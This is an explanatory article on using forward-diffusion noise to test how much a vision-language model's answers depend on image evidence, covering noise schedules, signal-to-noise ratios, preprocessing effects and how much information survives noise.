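# Diffusion noise as a test of how much a model's output depends on an image

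## Asking whether an answer came from the image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and some text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a photograph of a banana and a question about its colour, a VLM will very likely answer "yellow". That answer may be correct without depending on the photograph, since most bananas are yellow and the model's training text contains that fact many times. To test whether an answer came from the image, researchers can damage the image and check whether the output changes. A common method is forward diffusion, a process from image generation that shrinks pixel values and adds Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) step by step until almost only noise remains.

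Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tried this on a picture of a black banana among other colourful fruits. As the noise grew, the model's probability for "black" fell, and those for "yellow" and "green" rose. They took this as a sign that noise makes the model rely more on its language prior, which is what it would answer from the text alone. A black banana suits this test because the picture and the prior favour different answers. With a yellow banana, both would favour "yellow", so the answer could stay the same however much noise was added.

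The banana is only one example, but larger experiments by the same group point the same way. As noise increased, LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, scored lower on questions about objects. Noised pictures also led models to hallucinate objects that were not in the image. These tended to be objects that are common in MSCOCO, a photograph collection used in much VLM training, or that often appear alongside the objects actually present. Most published tests of this kind use open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to other models. The findings are consistent with noise removing visual evidence and the model relying on its prior instead, but they also fit other explanations. Distinguishing between these requires a closer look at the mechanism.

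### How a VLM produces an answer

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts those lists into visual tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model then receives a single sequence of standing instructions, followed by the visual tokens and the user's text. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes three open-weight models. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder is CLIP, the projector is a two-layer network, and the language model is Vicuna.

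Inside the language model, tokens pass information along through attention: each token takes in a weighted mix of itself and the tokens before it, with weights that sum to one. At the end comes a raw score, the logit, for every token that could come next. In the notation of Leng and colleagues,

$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the tokens produced so far. Dividing by the sum over all candidates turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks or draws one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

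This formula doesn't guarantee that a different $v$ gives different probabilities, and the order of training is a reason to expect that sometimes it won't. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers generally train the vision encoder and the language model separately, then align the two on captioned images, then fine-tune the whole model on instructions about images. So the language model can complete "bananas are" quite well before it is trained with any images.

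*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) the questions from six visual benchmarks without the visual input. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with it. That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models drew from the text. *Mirage* also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, this model beat all the frontier VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain.

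*MMGist* (2026) attributes such answers either to wording in the question or its options that leaves only one plausible answer, or to the language model having already learned the fact in question. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which is supposed to require expert knowledge. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes another case, found in two open-source VLMs, in which a model given no picture forms false visual content in its internal activations and answers as if it had one.

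A model that can answer from its prior without a picture may still rely on the picture when it has one. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested this by recolouring everyday objects, for example making a strawberry blue, and asking three 7-billion-parameter models what colour "this" strawberry was. The models named the colour shown 82–84% of the time, nearly as often as for objects in their normal colours. The picture also affected their answers about what colour *most* strawberries are, which were right only 38–47% of the time with a blue strawberry in view, compared with 84–87% with a red one. These models therefore do take colour from the image when the picture is clean. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured pictures from the same line of work and keeps only those where the model gives the shown colour when the question says "here" and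 the usual colour when it says "usually", so that both answers are known to be available to the model.

The results for counting are very different. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on pictures of familiar subjects with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures and 17.05% on the altered ones, where 75.7% of their answers matched the subject's usual number. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

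Most of those answers did not come from the legs or the stripes, but in another sense they did come from the image. The question was only how many legs "this animal" has, so the model had to recognise a bird before "two" became the expected number. Asking whether an answer depended on the image is therefore too vague. A test can at best measure visual dependence on specified evidence, such as the legs, meaning how much the output would change if that evidence were absent.

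### Why researchers change the input

The model already computes attention weights, and they can be drawn over the picture as a heat map of the patches that fed into the word "black", but a large weight does not mean a large effect. Kang and colleagues found visual tokens, mostly in the background, that attract heavy attention whatever the word. Blocking the flow of information from these tokens hardly changed performance, while blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it significantly. Mann and colleagues got the opposite result with a cruder method. Masking the 30% most-attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model. Both studies had to block or mask parts of the visual input to find out whether the heavily attended parts mattered.

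Mann and colleagues also checked whether sharply focused attention maps were associated with correct answers. Over 3,090 items, the correlation was essentially zero (0.001 on one measure of focus, −0.012 on another). This result is about reliability, and a model can use a patch and still be wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment against reading attention maps as a record of which patches the model used.

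Human intuition about where the evidence lies can also be unreliable. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced cause and effect through the vision encoders of VLMs and found that the visual tokens with a strong causal influence often lie outside the target region.

Input ablation is the deliberate removal of part of an input to see how much the output depends on it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) asks whether the answer would change if the evidence were absent. An attention map describes only one run of the model, so the direct way to answer the question is to run the model again without that evidence.

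These experiments repeatedly use two sets of yes-or-no questions, POPE and MME. Li and colleagues built POPE, whose questions are about whether an object, such as a chair, is in the image. The object is present for half of the questions. For the rest, it is chosen at random, from objects common across the dataset, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the image, which is the hardest case. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built MME, which covers 14 subtasks of perception and cognition. Each image has one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The MME score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly (50% by chance) to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly (25% by chance).

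### The argument behind a noise test

Suppose a researcher noises an image and compares the output before and after. Getting from that comparison to a verdict on dependence can take three premises:

1. The noised image no longer carries the evidence.
2. Noising the image changes nothing else that affects the output.
3. The measure would register a change in the output.

Which of them matter depends on how the comparison comes out.

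If the output changed, inferring that it depended on the evidence requires premise 2, because if noise also does something else to the model, that other effect could have changed the answer by itself. Premise 3 is not in doubt, because the measure did register a change (given enough runs to rule out the randomness of sampling tokens). The noise doesn't have to remove all of the evidence either. If losing half of it changes the answer, the answer depended on it.

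In the banana example, forward diffusion pulls pixel values towards the middle of their range, so the black peel does become less black, and part of the drop in "black" may reflect that change. The rise of "yellow" and "green" is better evidence that the model is relying on its prior, because Gaussian noise does not favour those colours over blue or purple, although the other fruits in the picture might. Asking the same question without any picture would help separate these explanations.

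Even that comparison is imperfect, because removing the image can also change more than the evidence. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that VLMs with text-only input become badly miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence stops matching how often they are right, even where accuracy stays relatively strong. It attributes this to a mismatch with the models' training, not merely to the missing information. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on visual questions without the images, once with no comment and once with a prompt that said the image was missing and told the model to guess. Accuracy was markedly lower with the instruction to guess, even though the model had no visual evidence in either case. What a model would answer from the text alone therefore depends on the setup, and it may well be different again when the image is noised.

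If the output did not change, concluding that it did not depend on the image requires premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 matters little here, because a side effect would have to cancel the loss of evidence almost exactly to hide it. Premise 1 matters because the black banana may still be visible through the noise, in which case even a model that relied entirely on the image would keep answering "black".

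As for premise 3, a model's POPE score can stay the same even when its probabilities change. When Li and colleagues tested MultiModal-GPT in 2023, it answered "yes" to every question about common objects and so scored 50%. If noise cut such a model's probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.60 on every question, the model would still answer "yes" each time and score 50%. A measure that compares probabilities would detect the change.

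Zhang's experiments are relevant to both premises, although they blur the region that a question is about instead of adding noise to the picture. Zhang took 83 samples on which the blur had barely changed the output probabilities of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and ran them through six VLMs. A simple classifier that read each model's vision encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones 72–79% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Blurring changed the most probable next token on only 2–11% of the samples. Zhang concludes that the encoder detects the blur but the language model does not carry that information through to its output.

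This addresses the worry that the blur was too weak for the models to detect, but it does not establish premise 1. A classifier that separates blurred chairs from sharp ones has detected blur, but the chair may still be recognisable. If it is, we would expect a model that relied on the chair to keep answering "yes".

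## How forward diffusion sets the amount of noise

Whether an object in a picture is still recognisable depends on how much noise the researcher added. Forward diffusion is convenient because a single number, the signal fraction, describes how much of the image is left, and researchers can calculate it from a formula in advance. Several papers give a step number instead, but "step 500" can leave more than half of the image's variance or practically none of it, depending on the setup.

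### From one step to many

Write the clean image as $x_0$, a long list of pixel values. Step $t$ of forward diffusion is then

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ holds one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The small number $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$, and the noise schedule is the list of these numbers for all steps. The factor $\sqrt{1-\beta_t}$ keeps the variance from growing. If $x_{t-1}$ has variance 1, the first term has variance $1-\beta_t$ and the second has variance $\beta_t$, so $x_t$ also has variance 1.

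Nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and substitute the first step into the second:

$$x_2 = \sqrt{\alpha_2\alpha_1}\;x_0 + \sqrt{\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1)}\;\varepsilon_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_2}\;\varepsilon_2$$

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians, so their sum is also Gaussian and its variance is the sum of theirs: $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2) = 1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. Two steps therefore do the same as a single step with $\alpha_1\alpha_2$ in place of $\alpha$. Every further step multiplies in one more factor, which gives

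$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Adding the noise takes one line of code, as a course page from the University of Cambridge shows. The line multiplies the image by one stored number and fresh noise by another, then adds the results.

The product $\bar\alpha_t$ is the signal fraction, the share of the noised image's variance that comes from the original. Contrast scales with the square root of variance, so at $\bar\alpha = 0.08$ the original keeps 28% of its contrast ($\sqrt{0.08}$), under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96.

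The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) carries the same information in another form:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 1 when image and noise contribute equally, and about 0.09 at $\bar\alpha = 0.08$. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the conversion $\bar\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-\lambda})$, where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the SNR. A noise schedule is therefore a curve of SNR against step number, and shifting the curve up or down changes the SNR at a given step.

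### Other ways of mixing in noise

"Adding Gaussian noise" can also mean adding noise without scaling down the image, or blending the two with weights that sum to one. *Noise schedules considered harmful*, a blog post on diffusion models, compares both with the standard form. They compare as follows for an image with variance 1, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise and $w$ is the weight on noise in the blend.

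| Method | Noised image | SNR | Total variance when SNR = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward diffusion | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon$ | $\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$ | 1 |
| Plain additive noise | $x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$ | $1/\sigma^2$ | 2 |
| Blend | $(1-w)\,x_0 + w\,\varepsilon$ | $(1-w)^2/w^2$ | 0.5 |

At equal SNR, the three results are the same picture up to a scale factor. For instance, dividing $x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ gives the forward-diffusion version. But a VLM receives the actual pixel values, and its encoder may well react differently to an input with twice the usual variance than to one with half the usual variance. Plain additive noise changes the variance most. According to *Noise schedules considered harmful*, $\sigma$ may have to reach about 100 to hide nearly all structure in an image with pixels between −1 and 1. Stable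 Diffusion 3, an image generator, uses the blend.

A "noise level of 0.5" is ambiguous. It gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1 if it is $\bar\alpha$ or the blend weight, 4 if it is the $\sigma$ of plain additive noise, and 3 if it is the standard deviation of the noise in forward diffusion.

Some papers also misprint the formula. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the correct distribution for $x_t$, but its next formula multiplies the noise by $1-\bar\alpha_t$ instead of $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, this gives an SNR of 90 instead of 9. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* (2025) omits the square root from the image term in one formula, though it gives the right scaling a few lines later. The code behind both papers may be correct, but a reader who copies a misprinted formula will get a different SNR.

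### Why a step number is not a dose

The schedule that most people mean by "linear" comes from the 2020 paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel that popularised diffusion models. Its $\beta_t$ rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. Each step removes only a little of the image, but the losses compound, and by step 500 only 8% of the variance comes from the image.

Nichol and Dhariwal later proposed the cosine schedule because the linear one gets too noisy too quickly for high-resolution images. *Text2Sign* (2026), which generates sign-language video, uses this schedule:

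$$\bar\alpha_t = \frac{f(t)}{f(0)}, \qquad f(t) = \cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t/T+s}{1+s}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $s$ is a small offset, commonly 0.008. This schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$ directly and derives the $\beta_t$ from it. At step 500 of 1,000 it leaves 49% of the variance.

The total number of steps also affects how much noise an image has at a given step. *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise* uses a linear schedule with almost the same first and last $\beta$, but spread over 5,000 steps. Step 500 therefore comes early, while $\beta$ is still small, and $\bar\alpha$ is 58%. Some diffusion software instead reduces every $\beta$ in proportion when the user asks for more steps, which keeps $\bar\alpha$ about the same at the half-way point.

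| Schedule | $\bar\alpha$ at step 200 | $\bar\alpha$ at step 500 | $\bar\alpha$ at step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1,000 steps | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| Cosine, 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Linear, 5,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Constant $\beta = 0.1$ | about $10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-23}$ | about $10^{-41}$ |

The last row is the schedule printed in Leng and colleagues' paper. Their one-step rule uses a constant $\gamma$ in place of $\beta_t$. According to their appendix, they set $\gamma$ to 0.1 for all experiments and used 500 steps for MME and 999 for POPE. The signal fraction after $t$ steps is therefore $0.9^t$, which falls to about half a percent by step 50. By step 500, the noised image is effectively pure noise.

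Their results don't fit $\gamma = 0.1$ well. They compared 200, 500, 700 and 999 steps as different noise levels, but with $\gamma = 0.1$ the images at all four would be pure noise, and the scores should differ only by chance. On the MME questions about hallucination, the score was 592 at 500 steps and 558 at 999. That gap is weak evidence by itself, since the standard deviation at 500 steps was 36. But they also describe a clear drop in POPE scores as the number of steps rises, and under that curve they print example pictures at several noise levels. With $\gamma = 0.1$, any gradual decline would be over within the first few dozen steps. The experiments therefore probably used a schedule that adds noise more slowly than the printed one.

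In the released code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *VCD* (2023), the noising function takes an image and a step number. The usage example passes no $\gamma$, so the noise schedule is the one built into the function. To find how much noise a published step number adds, readers need to compute $\bar\alpha$ from the function itself (in vcd_add_noise.py), because the constant in the paper is unreliable for this.

Later work reuses the number, so this matters beyond one paper. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) repeats the description of $N$ steps with $\gamma$ controlling the noise in each. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows the default settings of Leng and colleagues and gives the amount as "a total of 500 noise steps". *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark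 of methods against hallucination, uses "a diffusion timestep of t=500". None of these phrases determines $\bar\alpha$. At step 500, the 1,000-step linear schedule gives an SNR of 0.09, while the cosine schedule gives 0.98, more than eleven times as much.

The direction of time also varies. In the flow-matching literature, which uses the blend, time usually runs from pure noise at 0 to the clean image at 1. *Know, then Draw* (2026), a paper on an image-generating model, uses both directions. A time of 0.9 can therefore mean an image that is almost clean or one that is almost pure noise.

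None of this makes one schedule better than another for testing a VLM. An image generator needs a schedule because it has to learn to undo noise at every level, whereas a noise test needs only the final noise level. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that the choice of schedule matters little. Its method protects VLMs from maliciously altered images by adding noise in small steps and then restoring the image with a diffusion model. Replacing the linear schedule with a cosine or exponential one made no material difference to performance. The paper's explanation is that the schedule only slightly changes when the image has enough noise.

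Choosing the amount of noise first and working back to the step is simpler. In *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026), the user picks a noise level $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and the software finds the step at which $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is closest to $\eta^2$. For $\eta = 0.5$, the target is $\bar\alpha = 0.75$, which is at about step 165 of the 1,000-step linear schedule and about step 328 of the cosine one. The resulting images have practically the same SNR.

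### Where in the pipeline the noise goes in

Before a photograph reaches the vision encoder, software resizes it to the encoder's input size, converts the pixels to a scale from 0 to 1, and normalises them by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation for each colour. The result is a tensor, an array of numbers. DAMO-NLP-SG and *CONCOR* both add noise to this tensor, so no later step changes the amount of noise before the encoder receives it. Adding noise to the original file instead can result in a very different amount.

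Resizing has the largest effect. If the software shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of $k \times k$ pixels, the picture changes little because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike. The noise largely cancels out because it is independent from pixel to pixel, so its standard deviation falls by a factor of $k$ and its variance by $k^2$.

A photograph of 1,344 × 1,344 pixels noised to $\bar\alpha = 0.08$ has an SNR of 0.085. LLaVA-1.5's encoder works at 336 × 336, so $k = 4$ and averaging each block of pixels cuts the noise variance by a factor of 16. The SNR rises to as much as 1.4, a signal fraction of 0.58. The true figure is somewhat lower because averaging also removes some fine texture. Software that keeps one pixel from each block instead of averaging leaves the noise at full strength. Enlarging a small noised picture turns each noisy pixel into a blotch several pixels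 wide.

Developers of image generators also have to adjust noise for image size, since a larger picture needs more noise to be equally corrupted. *Noise schedules considered harmful* reports a rule from two 2023 papers, one by Chen and one by Hoogeboom and colleagues, that halving both the width and the height requires four times the SNR, which matches the $k^2$ above. Recent models include such a correction. *HiUni* (2026) scales its noise with the number of patches in the image. *Know, then Draw* shifts its schedule with resolution and also uses noise with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, which by itself cuts the SNR to a quarter. A researcher who borrows noising code from a generator may inherit these settings without noticing.

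The pixel scale also changes how strong the noise is relative to the image, because the formula assumes an image with variance 1. Suppose a photograph has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its standard deviation is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and close to 1 after normalisation. With $\bar\alpha$ set to 0.5, the SNR is then about 1 for the normalised image, 1/4 on the −1-to-1 scale and 1/16 on the 0-to-1 scale. People who train generators can usually tolerate these differences, but in a noise test they could determine whether the chair is still visible. For the same reason, noise obscures a foggy photograph more than a high-contrast one at the same $\bar\alpha$.

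The scale also determines which colour the picture fades towards as its values shrink to zero. Zero is mid-grey on the −1-to-1 scale, black on the 0-to-1 scale, and roughly the average colour of the normalisation data after normalisation. In the banana example, fading to black would darken every fruit and could push the model towards "black" even while the noise was hiding the evidence for that answer.

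An image file holds only a fixed range of values, so saving a noised picture clips everything outside that range. For pure noise with variance 1 on the −1-to-1 scale, about 32% of the values lie outside, and clipping them reduces the variance to about 0.52. Clipping also darkens bright regions on average, because it cuts off more of the upward noise than the downward noise, and it lightens dark regions for the opposite reason. Researchers who run an open-weight model can avoid clipping by feeding it the tensor directly. Those who test a commercial model through an interface that takes image files have to add noise before the provider resizes the picture, and usually accept some clipping.

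### What a study has to report

Another group can reproduce the amount of noise if the study gives $\bar\alpha$ or the SNR, together with the mixing formula. A step number also works if the study includes the schedule the code actually ran. The group also needs the resolution and pixel scale at which the noise was added, any later resizing and its method, and whether values were clipped. Because the noise is random, the study should also give the number of separate draws per image and, ideally, the random seeds.

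Researchers with access to the encoder's input can check the amount of noise directly by running the clean and noised pictures through the same preprocessing and computing the correlation between the two resulting tensors. With forward diffusion and no clipping, the correlation is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$, so its square is the signal fraction. Overall scaling doesn't affect a correlation, so the check also works for plain additive noise and for the blend. For the photograph noised at full size and then shrunk four-fold, the squared correlation would be about 0.58 instead of the intended 0.08.

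## What the noise removes from an image and what survives

The first premise of a noise test is that the noise has removed the evidence from the image. Whether it has depends on what the evidence is as well as on how much noise was added. At a signal fraction of 0.08, for example, a sofa that fills a third of a photograph may still be recognisable after the label on a bottle beside it has disappeared.

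### Fine detail goes first

An image is a sum of wave patterns of many widths. The broad patterns, or low spatial frequencies, make up the layout and the large shapes. The narrow ones, or high frequencies, make up edges and texture. In *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024), a blog post, Sander Dieleman measured the power of each frequency (the square of the pattern's strength) in a sample of photographs. Power fell steeply with frequency $f$, close to the rule

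$$P(f) \propto f^{-\alpha}$$

In natural images $\alpha$ is often close to 2. Dieleman's sample gave 2.454, probably because many of the pictures contained man-made objects, whose smooth surfaces have little fine detail.

Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, on average, so it swamps the weak high frequencies long before it affects the strong low ones. Forward diffusion multiplies the image's power by $\bar\alpha$ and adds noise of power $1-\bar\alpha$. The two are equally strong at a cutoff frequency $f^*$, and setting them equal gives

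$$f^* \propto \mathrm{SNR}^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the cutoff is proportional to the square root of the SNR, so cutting the SNR by a factor of 100 lowers the cutoff by a factor of 10. With $\alpha = 2.454$, the same cut lowers it by a factor of about 6.5. Dieleman credits Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin with first applying this kind of analysis to diffusion models, in *Generative modelling with inverse heat dissipation* (2022).

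In a greyscale image of 336 × 336 pixels with variance 1 and a spectrum of exactly $1/f^2$, the cutoff at an SNR of 1 is about 56 cycles across the width of the picture. At $\bar\alpha = 0.08$ it is about 17 cycles, so one light stripe and one dark stripe together cover about 20 pixels. Patterns narrower than that are typically weaker than the noise.

Dieleman cautions that the relationship holds on average over many images, and that a single photograph can depart from it. A brick wall or a striped shirt, for instance, concentrates a lot of power in a narrow band of high frequencies, so its pattern may outlast broader but fainter shapes nearby. The change from "mostly image" to "mostly noise" is also gradual, and an SNR of 1 is an arbitrary cutoff.

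The order also depends on the noise being flat. Noise with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, like that of a typical photograph, would obscure all of the photograph's frequencies at the same rate. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) examines whether image generators need the usual order, or could produce all frequencies at once or fine detail first. The standard noise test uses flat noise, so it removes small print much more effectively than furniture.

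### Weak evidence adds up

The cutoff compares image and noise at one frequency at a time, but a detector can combine faint evidence from many pixels. Suppose the question is whether a uniform patch of $N$ pixels is present at a known place, and the patch is brighter than its background by $c$, in units of the image's standard deviation. Forward diffusion shrinks the difference to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,c$ in each pixel. Adding up the pixels gives a total difference of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,cN$. The noise partly cancels in the sum, so its standard deviation grows only to $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha)N}$. The ratio of the two is the detectability:

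$$d' = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;c\,\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}} = c\,\sqrt{N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}$$

If the patch is present half the time, the best possible detector answers correctly with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

At $\bar\alpha = 0.08$ and $c = 0.2$, the noise in each pixel is 17 times as strong as the difference to be detected. Even so, $d'$ is about 6 for an object of 100 × 100 pixels, and the best detector is almost never wrong. For a detail of 5 × 5 pixels, $d'$ is about 0.3, which is hardly better than guessing.

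| Patch, with $c = 0.2$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.5$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.08$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.01$ | $\bar\alpha = 0.0003$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 pixels | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 84% | 57% |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 98% | 72% | 58% | 51% |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 69% | 56% | 52% | 50% |

The percentages are the best detector's accuracy. On the 1,000-step linear schedule, the second and last columns of figures correspond to steps 500 and 900.

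The patch doesn't have to be uniform. For any two candidate pictures $x_A$ and $x_B$,

$$d' = \sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}\;\lVert x_A - x_B\rVert$$

where the last factor is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, covering 100 × 100 pixels at a contrast of 0.2, therefore has the same $d'$ of about 6, even though its frequency is far above the cutoff. Noise can dominate a frequency and still leave a known pattern at that frequency easy to detect.

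With this version of the formula, a researcher who has a photograph of a bird with two legs and an edited copy with three can compute $d'$ before running any model. A colour image has three values per pixel, each with its own noise, so $d'$ can be up to $\sqrt{3}$ times higher than in greyscale. The formula also agrees with the resolution rule in *Noise schedules considered harmful*, since an image with a quarter of the pixels needs four times the SNR for the same $d'$.

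Large areas of strong colour are especially hard to remove. Suppose the black banana covers 12,000 pixels and black differs from yellow by two standard deviations. Even at the last step of the linear schedule, where $\bar\alpha$ is 0.00004, $d'$ is 1.4 and the best detector would choose correctly between black and yellow about three times in four. So unless the noise was stronger than that, the pixels still contained information about the banana's colour when the model in Leng and colleagues' example moved towards "yellow". This doesn't weaken their result, since premise 1 matters only when the answer stays the same.

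The best detector knows which two pictures it is choosing between, including where the object is and what it looks like. A VLM doesn't, so it may perform far worse. The calculation is therefore most useful when $d'$ is close to zero, because then no model can recover the evidence from the pixels and premise 1 holds. A high $d'$ means only that the pixels still contain the evidence.

### Mutual information and the best denoiser

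Mutual information measures how much the noised image still reveals about the original as a whole. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the original that comes from seeing the noised version, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, proved a simple link between this quantity and the error of a denoiser:

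$$\frac{dI}{d\,\mathrm{SNR}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mmse}(\mathrm{SNR})$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), and mmse is the squared error of the best possible denoiser, summed over all pixels. The equation holds for any distribution of images with finite variance.

In their most intuitive proof, a tiny increase in the SNR is equivalent to a second, extremely noisy observation of the same image. An observation that noisy adds information equal to half its SNR times the variance the first observation left unexplained, which is the error of the best denoiser. The same increase in SNR therefore adds more information where denoising is still poor.

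For a single pixel value with a Gaussian distribution and variance 1, the formulas are short:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\mathrm{SNR}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\bar\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{mmse} = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{SNR}} = 1-\bar\alpha$$

At $\bar\alpha = 0.08$, the best denoiser leaves 92% of the variance unexplained and each noised pixel value carries 0.06 bits. If the pixels were independent, a 336 × 336 image would carry about 6,800 bits. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph share much of their information, so the true total is lower. For a Gaussian image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, the formula for correlated pixels gives roughly 3,700 bits, while a yes-or-no answer needs only one. Real photographs with that spectrum carry at most this much, because a Gaussian distribution gives the maximum.

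The equation also gives an upper limit on the information that remains. Mutual information is zero at an SNR of zero, so at any higher SNR it equals half the area under the best denoiser's error curve up to that point. A trained denoiser makes at least as much error as the best one, so half the area under its curve is at least as large as the mutual information. Premise 1 requires such an upper limit. A classifier that fails to find the evidence doesn't provide one, since a better classifier might succeed.

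In practice, the upper limit on the total information that survives is rarely low enough to show that the noise has effectively erased the image. For a greyscale image of 336 × 336 pixels, the simplest limit, which assumes that the denoiser learns nothing, falls below one bit only when $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.00001, and the linear schedule stops at four times that value.

For a noise test, how much information the image keeps about the evidence matters more than how much it keeps in total. Guo and colleagues also work out the case of an input with two equally likely values, which fits a question such as "is the patch there or not?" At $\bar\alpha = 0.08$, the noised picture retains more than 0.98 of the one bit about whether the 100 × 100 object is there, but less than 0.02 of the bit for the 5 × 5 detail. A noised image can therefore keep thousands of bits about its layout while losing almost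 all the information about the detail needed to answer the question.

### Where an image loses its class

In practice, a model usually has to name a kind of thing, such as a leopard, that could appear in any pose and any light, rather than identify a patch of known shape. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied how noise affects this sort of information. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, noised each one to a chosen step, and had a diffusion model turn the result back into a clean picture. They did not give the model the class, so anything the new picture shared with the original had either survived the noise or arisen by chance.

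With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. Past a certain noise level, the new picture usually showed something else, though often with parts of the original. The leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and with more noise a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car became a sofa whose armrests were shaped like the car's headlights.

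To measure this, the researchers fed 10,000 original pictures and their regenerated versions to ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose five best guesses include the right class 96.9% of the time. At each layer, they compared the two sets of activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the patterns match and near 0 when they are unrelated. For the final class scores, the similarity fell sharply at about half of the 1,000 steps. In the early layers, which respond to small local features, it began to fall sooner but declined smoothly, and after the sharp drop in the class scores, these layers matched best. Three networks of another design, ResNet, showed the same pattern.

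OpenAI's published settings for its unconditional 256 × 256 model use the linear schedule with 1,000 steps, so $\bar\alpha$ is about 0.08 half-way through. At that level, the best detector would still find a faint 100 × 100 patch 99.8% of the time. The results are compatible because the detector chooses between two known pictures, while the diffusion model has to settle on one of a thousand classes with no hint about what to look for. The question "Is there a leopard?" falls between these two tasks in difficulty.

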